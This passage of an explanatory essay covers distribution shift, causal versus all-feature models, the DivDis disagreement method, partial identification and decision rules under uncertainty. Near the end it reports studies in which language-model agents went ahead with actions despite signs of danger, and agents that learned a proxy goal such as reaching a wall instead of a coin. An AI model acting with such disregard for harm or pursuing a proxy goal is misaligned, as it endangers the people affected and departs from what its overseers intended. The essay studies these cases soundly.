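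They sorted the features of each task using published research, official sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the 25 features included:

- 4 causal ones, which almost certainly affect the diagnosis and which it is unlikely to affect: education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- 13 more that are arguably causal, such as weight and exercise, which affect diabetes but also change after a diagnosis.
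- 6 anticausal ones, such as high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely.

They then trained many kinds of model on the causal features, on the causal and arguably causal features together, and on all features. Models trained on all features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in the training environments and in the new one. Models trained on the causal and arguably causal features came second, and those trained on the causal features alone came last.

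Using all features unsurprisingly gave higher accuracy in the training environment, because extra features can only add information. In seven tasks, models using all features also lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment, although causal features should have made this loss smaller. The loss was smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave everyone the most common answer. In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

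Methods that search the data for causal or invariant features did no better. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four similar methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the larger causal set. Algorithms for finding causes mostly returned none. One that did return some listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although unemployment reduces the number of weeks worked.

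Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added the remaining features one at a time to the larger causal set, and, in most tasks, tried 500 random subsets of features. Almost nothing beat using all features. The exception was predicting whether a pupil answers a maths question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tests improved accuracy at new schools. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study. Perhaps schools differ in which skills they have taught, so the skill's effect is real but varies between schools.

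These checks are good evidence against one or two sorting mistakes. They are weaker evidence that no rare combination of features works, since 25 features have more than 33 million subsets. They can't help if an important cause is missing from the data, because then no subset contains it.

### Was it a fair test of causal features?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage over using only causal ones. They found that many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that Nastl and Hardt either labelled some features wrongly or had no record of other factors that affected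 both the features and the label.

I think this explains the result but doesn't justify the advice to use causal features. Machlanski and colleagues could see which relations changed because they had data from the new environment, whereas someone choosing features in advance can only judge what the causes are. Nastl and Hardt made that judgement carefully and still didn't identify the stable features. They agree that their findings don't contradict the theory, and say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these.

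Another reply is that the theory covers only the worst case, not mild changes. In the example with rainfall, a river and a gauge, the variance of the gauge's noise would have to rise from 1 to 12 before ignoring the gauge gave better predictions. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also showed that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the label is

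$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a list of others, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $s$ stays at 1, the model with all features does better, and if it changes to −1, the model with only $x$ does. We can also work out where the advantage changes hands. Let $V$ be the variance of $b^\top r$, let the noise have variance 1, and let $x$ and $r$ be independent with mean 0. The mean squared error is then $1+(1-s)^2V$ with all features and $1+s^2V$ with only $x$. So the extra features are worth keeping until they have lost half their effect. (The equation computes $y$ from $r$, so $r$ looks more like a cause whose effect changes than like a non-causal feature. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

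### When something unrecorded changes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of ERM and of using all features to hidden common causes. Suppose doctors give higher doses in hospitals with sicker patients, so that a hospital's average dose equals the severity of its cases, and recovery equals the dose minus twice the severity. Within any hospital, patients given higher doses recover better, but hospitals with higher average doses have worse average recovery. In a similar simulation, ordinary regression, IRM, risk extrapolation and GroupDRO all learned a negative relation.

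No rule that uses the dose alone is right in every hospital, so IRM has no invariant rule to find. But a model that also receives each hospital's average dose can learn to subtract twice that average from the patient's dose. It can do this in a new hospital without any labels, provided doctors there choose doses in the same way. Like the average dose, extra features can help even if they don't cause the label, because they provide information about the hidden factor.

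Reddy and colleagues also measured accuracy with Nastl and Hardt's groups of features, averaged over several of the same tasks.

| Model and test data | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, training environments | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Boosted trees, new environment | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, training environments | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
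| Neural network, new environment | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

The small causal set is clearly the worst. But going from the larger causal set to all features barely improves the trees in a new environment and makes the neural network slightly worse. These runs used random settings, so they don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who compared the best models they could find. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from including the arguably causal features.

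The evidence that hidden factors changed in the real data is less clear. For seven of eight datasets, Reddy and colleagues estimate that the environment gives about 2 units of information about the label once the inputs are known. That can't be right, because a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. Writing $I$ for the information one variable gives about another, $X$ for the inputs, $Y$ for the label and $E$ for the environment, the quantity must also satisfy

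$$I(Y;E\mid X)=I(X;E\mid Y)+I(Y;E)-I(X;E).$$

Putting the other three estimates into this formula gives values from 0.02 to 0.42. All are above zero, as expected if the relation changed, but they exceed the estimated change in the inputs in only three of the eight datasets.

### Why a method fails to help

A method that relies on an assumption about change can fail to beat ERM because the assumption is false, because training didn't produce a model that satisfies it, or because the test didn't contain the change the method is meant to handle. Test accuracy alone can't show which of these happened, but the design of an experiment sometimes can.

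Nastl and Hardt's models that used only causal features never received the other features, so their poor results can't be due to a failure to learn to ignore them. The remaining possible explanations are that some relations changed despite being causal, that some causes were missing from the data, and that the shifts were too mild to make the other features harmful. Machlanski and colleagues' plots suggest that the other features were mostly stable in the tasks they examined.

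For the coloured digits, IRM's assumption is true and the change is present. If IRM still relies on colour, the cause must be the training or the choice of settings. In DomainBed, a different way of choosing settings raised IRM's accuracy from 52% to 70%. On the other six datasets, a perfect version of IRM might also have tied with ERM, because those datasets may not contain the kind of change IRM is designed to handle.

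The result on photographs of faces is harder to explain, because the spurious association did change and IRM still did slightly worse than ERM. One could investigate by changing the spurious attribute in each photograph and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, training failed to make the model ignore the attribute. If they don't and accuracy is still poor, then the attribute was probably useful or the remaining features weren't stable.

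Knowing what changed has helped with real data. Nastl and Hardt describe work by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models that used clinical concepts, which group all entries for the same bodily measurement, stayed accurate. Experts could define those groups because they knew that a new computer system changes how staff record blood pressure without changing what the measurement means.

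Nastl and Hardt's other example is a change that the data couldn't have contained. Cooper and colleagues built a model to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could treat at home. Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that patients with asthma died less often in such records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would predict well for held-out patients from any of the 78 hospitals in the data, since those hospitals also gave asthma patients intensive care. But if doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, it would underestimate the risk for patients with asthma, who would no longer get that care.

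## How to act while several processes remain possible

Caruana and colleagues knew how hospitals treat asthma, but people often have to decide without knowing enough to settle on one process. The clinic in the cough example must do this. It treats anyone whose chance of illness is above 50%. A coughing person in the second town has a 31% chance of being ill if covariate shift occurred, 80% if label shift occurred, and 16% if quarry dust makes healthy people cough.

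The clinic could look for data that distinguish these processes, report a range, weigh the processes by how likely they are, or choose the decision that does the least damage if the worst process is the true one. It could also decline to decide and ask for help.

### Getting data that separate the candidates

Diagnosing a few coughing people will help, but counting more coughs won't. Suppose the clinic tests ten coughing people and concludes that label shift occurred if at least six are ill. It will be wrong about 5% of the time if 31% of coughing people are ill, and about 3% of the time if 80% are. It doesn't need to distinguish 31% from 16%, since it would treat nobody in either case.

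Diagnoses can also show that the list of candidate processes is incomplete. If 55 of 100 coughing people turned out to be ill, none of the three would be plausible.

Which data to collect depends on where the candidate processes differ. In the exercise and mood example, an experiment that sets how much people exercise would work. In the cow and camel example, photographs from a country with sandy pastures would work. In both cases, we assume that someone can get the data before the decision is due and that the process won't change again afterwards.

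Photographs present a further problem because nobody has a list of the rules a network might learn. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis, a method that makes the network produce the candidate rules itself. The method needs labelled training pictures and unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use the model.

1. Build a network with a shared body and several output heads, usually two, each of which gives its own label to every picture.
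2. Train every head to label the training pictures correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled pictures.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of those right.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise a single sum:

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D(f_i).$$

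Here $L$ is the loss of head $f_i$ on the labelled pictures. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, and is zero if the predictions are independent. $D$ penalises a head whose overall mix of labels is far from what the user expects, so that no head can label every new picture "cow". Lee and colleagues aim for independence instead of total disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of a background rule still uses only the background.

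The hardest test of DivDis used bird pictures in which every waterbird in the training set had a water background and every landbird a land background. The score was accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while two independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better of two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0%, so training for independence accounted for most of the gain. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two methods that retrained on 128. On tissue images from a new hospital, it scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. It did much worse on photographs of faces, scoring 55% on the worst group, while a rival that used group annotations to choose its settings reached 81%.

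### What the disagreement method takes for granted

DivDis can succeed only if the unlabelled pictures include some on which the candidate rules disagree, so more unlabelled pictures of cows on grass would not help. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that the requirement is stricter. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second network to contradict the first on every unlabelled picture.

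Suppose the first network learned the background rule. DivDis looks for a second rule that is independent of the first, and the shape rule fits that description if half the animals in the unlabelled pictures stand on the wrong ground. If all of them do, the two rules disagree on every picture, which is the pattern D-BAT looks for. Benoit and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple task with two features. In tests on images, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suits it. Choosing between the methods therefore requires guessing how often animals in the new pictures stand on the wrong ground, which you can't count without labels.

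The network matters as well. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets tested. Another experiment kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. A simple network scored higher than a ResNet with one set of images (89% against 57%) but lower with the other (55% against 77%).

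Training more heads may not help find the right rule. Going from two heads to five gave no meaningful improvement, and Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose four new pictures all show cows, and seven rules label them CCMM, MMCC, CMCM, MCMC, CMMC, MCCM and MMMM, where C means "cow" and M means "camel". These rules are highly diverse, since any two agree on at most half the pictures, yet none gets more than two pictures right. DivDis works when the network's inductive bias makes the right rule one of the first few it finds.

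### Noticing that there is a question to ask

AI alignment researchers call the task of spotting such cases identifying inductive ambiguities. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, introduces it with a story about a neural network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs of a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A person seeing the same photographs might have asked which difference mattered.

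Asking the user about borderline cases isn't enough. A learner that already identifies tanks by brightness might show its user random pixels of medium brightness. The user says these aren't tanks, and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures contain tanks. Arbital suggests looking for a second idea that also explains the labels, for instance by blocking the first idea and training the learner again. The user then has to choose between the two, because both fit the examples.

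The tank story is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, the country, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud. None of them leads to a primary source. The story likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently no one ever confirmed his suggestion. The closest real research, by Kanal and Randall in 1964, reports no such failure, and a related study from 1962 describes a processing step that removes overall brightness.

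The essay recommends using real examples instead. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have the drain that treats it. A model trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the drain rather than the collapsed lung, and then miss the patients who still need a drain.

### Reporting a range

If we can't get data that would tell the processes apart, the data we have may still rule out some answers. Economists call this partial identification. Suppose a clinic invites 1,000 people for a test, 800 come, and 240 of those are ill. The 200 who stayed away could all be healthy or all be ill, so the share of the 1,000 who are ill is somewhere between 24% and 44%. If the clinic invited ten times as many people and 80% came again, the range would still be 20 percentage points wide.

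Assumptions narrow the range. If the absentees are no more likely to be ill than the people who came, the range is 24% to 30%. If they are exactly as likely to be ill, the answer is 30%. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but those conclusions deserve less trust. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility and objects to the habit of assuming whatever is needed to get a single number.

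The same approach works for the second town. If 80% of ill people cough there, as in the first town, at least 20% of healthy people do, and illness is at least as common as before, then the chance of illness given a cough is between 16% and 80%. That range settles whether to treat if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 50%.

A range can also cover cases nobody has tried. In one of Manski's applications, a trial tests a drug at some doses but not others. Suppose 60% of patients still have the disease with no drug and 20% with two tablets. If taking more of the drug never brings the disease back in any patient, between 20% and 60% would have it with one tablet. With three tablets, the range is 0% to 20%, provided the assumption also holds beyond the doses in the trial.

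### Predicting an AI system from its past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses ranges to work out what observers can infer about an AI system's future decisions from its past behaviour. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims for as many good outcomes as possible. Observers have records of how patients fared under each treatment, and they assume that the AI's internal model of the world predicts those results correctly. Every patient then starts taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a good level, and the observers want to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

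In the records, 40% of patients already had good blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. All percentages in the table are shares of all patients.

| Treatment | Good outcomes among those who already had good blood pressure | Possible good outcomes among the rest | Total with the second drug |
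|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% to 60% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 0% to 60% | 40% to 100% |

B's success rate could be up to 80 percentage points higher than A's or up to 40 points lower. Bellot and colleagues give two processes that both reproduce the records exactly. Under the first, A would succeed in 20% of patients and B in 80%; under the second, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. An AI whose internal model matches the first process will choose B, and one whose model matches the second will choose A, even though both have behaved perfectly well so far.

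Past behaviour is more informative when the new conditions were already common. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure, and patients with both good blood pressure and a successful outcome had made up 80% of those given B and 50% of those given A, then B's success rate under the new conditions would be between 80% and 90%, and A's between 50% and 60%. Observers could therefore be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

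Bellot and colleagues also prove that if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the records rule out no decision. Records from several environments and assumptions about where hidden common causes can be both narrow the range. Doubts about the AI widen it. If the AI aims not at a good outcome but at something that accompanies one at least 90% of the time, observers can guarantee only that it doesn't rate B more than 64 points below A, instead of 40.

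These results concern what an observer can determine from behaviour alone. Inspecting the AI's internal model would provide other evidence. Ranges in general can fail by being too wide to help, or by being narrow because of a false assumption.

### Weighing the candidates

A clinic that has to act can give each process a probability and average. If only covariate shift and label shift are possible, and label shift has probability $p$, the chance that a coughing person is ill is

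$$0.80\,p+0.31\,(1-p).$$

This passes 50% when $p$ is above about 0.39. Reporting this break-even value along with the decision is useful because two doctors who put the probability of label shift at 30% and 50% can then see exactly what they disagree about.

The cough counts can't settle that disagreement, because both processes predict the same counts. The probability has to come from other information, such as how often outbreaks and dust storms happen in the region.

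Sometimes one mistake is so much worse than the other that the same action is best under every process that remains possible. The 50% threshold is right only if a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad. If missing an illness were four times as bad, the threshold would be 20%, and the clinic should treat coughing people because their probability of illness is above 20% under either process.

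Averaging obscures how much the number of errors could vary. With equal weights, the average is 55%, which isn't the true share under either process. If the clinic treats 1,000 coughing people on that basis, it will be wrong about either 200 or 690 of them, not the 450 that the average implies, because a mistake about the process affects every patient at once.

### Guarding against the worst candidate

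Someone who doesn't trust any set of weights can compare the worst cases instead. If the clinic treats all coughing people, it makes the wrong decision for 69% of them under covariate shift and 20% under label shift. If it treats none, it makes the wrong decision for 31% under covariate shift and 80% under label shift. A clinic that wants the smallest worst-case error should therefore treat them all, since 69% is lower than 80%.

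Manski prefers a different rule, based on regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision for the process that was actually true. Treating everyone has a regret of 38 points under covariate shift and none under label shift. Treating nobody has a regret of 60 points under label shift and none under covariate shift. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. When a planner can give different treatments to similar people, that option is a split. If $M_1$ is the largest regret from treating everyone and $M_0$ the largest from treating nobody, the share to treat is

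$$\frac{M_0}{M_0+M_1}=\frac{60}{60+38}\approx 61\%.$$

The largest regret is then about 23 points. The table shows what each rule recommends for coughing people, first with two candidates and then with dust as a third.

| Rule | Covariate shift or label shift | With dust added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Treat all (55% ill on average) | Treat none (42%) |
| Label shift 25%, the rest shared equally | Treat none (43%) | Treat none (38%) |
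| Smallest worst-case error, same decision for all | Treat all (69% against 80%) | Treat none (80% against 84%) |
| Smallest maximum regret, same decision for all | Treat all (38 points against 60) | Treat none (60 against 68) |
| Smallest maximum regret, split allowed | Treat 61% | Treat 47% |

Adding one candidate process reverses three of the five recommendations, even though the data haven't changed. The worst-case rules are no safer than averaging in this respect. They don't require weights, but they give an implausible process as much influence as a likely one, so their recommendations depend on which processes are included.

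Minimising worst-case error can also mean ignoring the data. If the clinic may treat some coughing people and not others, it minimises worst-case error by treating a random half of them, which guarantees an error rate of 50% under every process. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a related result about adopting a new policy whose effect the data only partly identify. A planner who maximises the worst-case outcome will keep the status quo whatever the data. The paper also proves that, in its setting, every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all possible states and better in some. Admissibility therefore can't rule out any of them, and choosing one takes a further judgement.

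The choice between the two treatments in the AI example also depends on the decision rule. A health service with the same records would give everyone B if it chose the treatment with the better worst outcome, which is 40% for B and 20% for A. Using Manski's formula, it would give B to two-thirds of patients and A to the rest. This limits the largest regret to 27 points, compared with 40 for giving everyone B.

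Some people object that splitting treats equal patients unequally. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, though he accepts that they end up with different ones. Unlike the other rules, splitting is also an experiment, because it assigns treatments at random. After the first hundred patients, the health service will know more about which process is true and can change the share of patients who get each treatment.

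### Declining to decide

The clinic can use different rules for different people. Among people who don't cough, the chance of illness is 3%, 20% or 4% under the three processes, so the clinic can send them home without knowing which process is true. It needs more information only about the people who cough. This suggests a policy of acting when the best decision is the same under every candidate process, and otherwise referring the case to someone who can find out more.

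The policy works only if help will arrive or waiting is safe, and waiting isn't safe for a patient with sepsis. The policy also becomes useless if the list of candidates is too long. Every combination of labels for the two untried bowls of oatmeal fits the data, so a learner that kept all of them as candidates would never make a prediction.

A system also has to detect when it is uncertain. Researchers tested this with agents trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand wall, so "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" fitted the training equally well. They wanted the agents to ask for help when the coin was somewhere else. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did badly, probably because moving the coin hardly changes the picture. A simpler rule, asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it, did better.

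### How people and language models handle ambiguous tasks

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on the same ambiguous tasks. Each task was to label sentences X or Y according to a hidden feature. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and either could determine its label.

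In one experiment, participants saw two sentences whose labels fitted either of two features, then had to label a third. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two large models trained with human feedback came close, and the other models did poorly. When the instruction left the feature out, people and most models were right about half the time, as expected. The exception was a task about negation, where people scored 100% without being told what to look for. People seem to find the word "not" so noticeable that they assume it matters, an inductive bias that happened to suit this task.

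In another experiment, participants labelled twenty sentences and learned the right answer after each. If the two features vary independently, every sentence after the first has an even chance of showing which one determines the label, so only about 6% of tasks are still ambiguous after five sentences. The best model did better than people, but both fell well short of an ideal learner, which answers correctly once the examples leave only one possibility. Tamkin and colleagues warn that people may have been tired or distracted.

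After training on 272 examples from four of the tasks, an ordinary language model became about as good as the best model on the other two. Training on examples in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. Training on ambiguous examples therefore helped with features the model hadn't been trained on, though all the tasks had the same format and only two candidates.

These models are several generations old. The experiments also required an answer every time, so they measured how well people and models choose between candidates, not whether they would have asked for clarification. In experiments from 2025, language-model agents tended by default to act even when there were signs of danger. Researchers then told the agents in the prompt that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Average safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while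 helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

Deciding when to ask a person for help also requires an estimate of uncertainty. Another 2025 experiment examined the probabilities models gave their answers to multiple-choice questions. Before the final stages of training, these were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. After the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, the probabilities were no longer well calibrated, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right. Such probabilities can help decide which questions to pass to a person first, but they are a poor basis for a cutoff like the clinic's 39%, which requires accurate probabilities.
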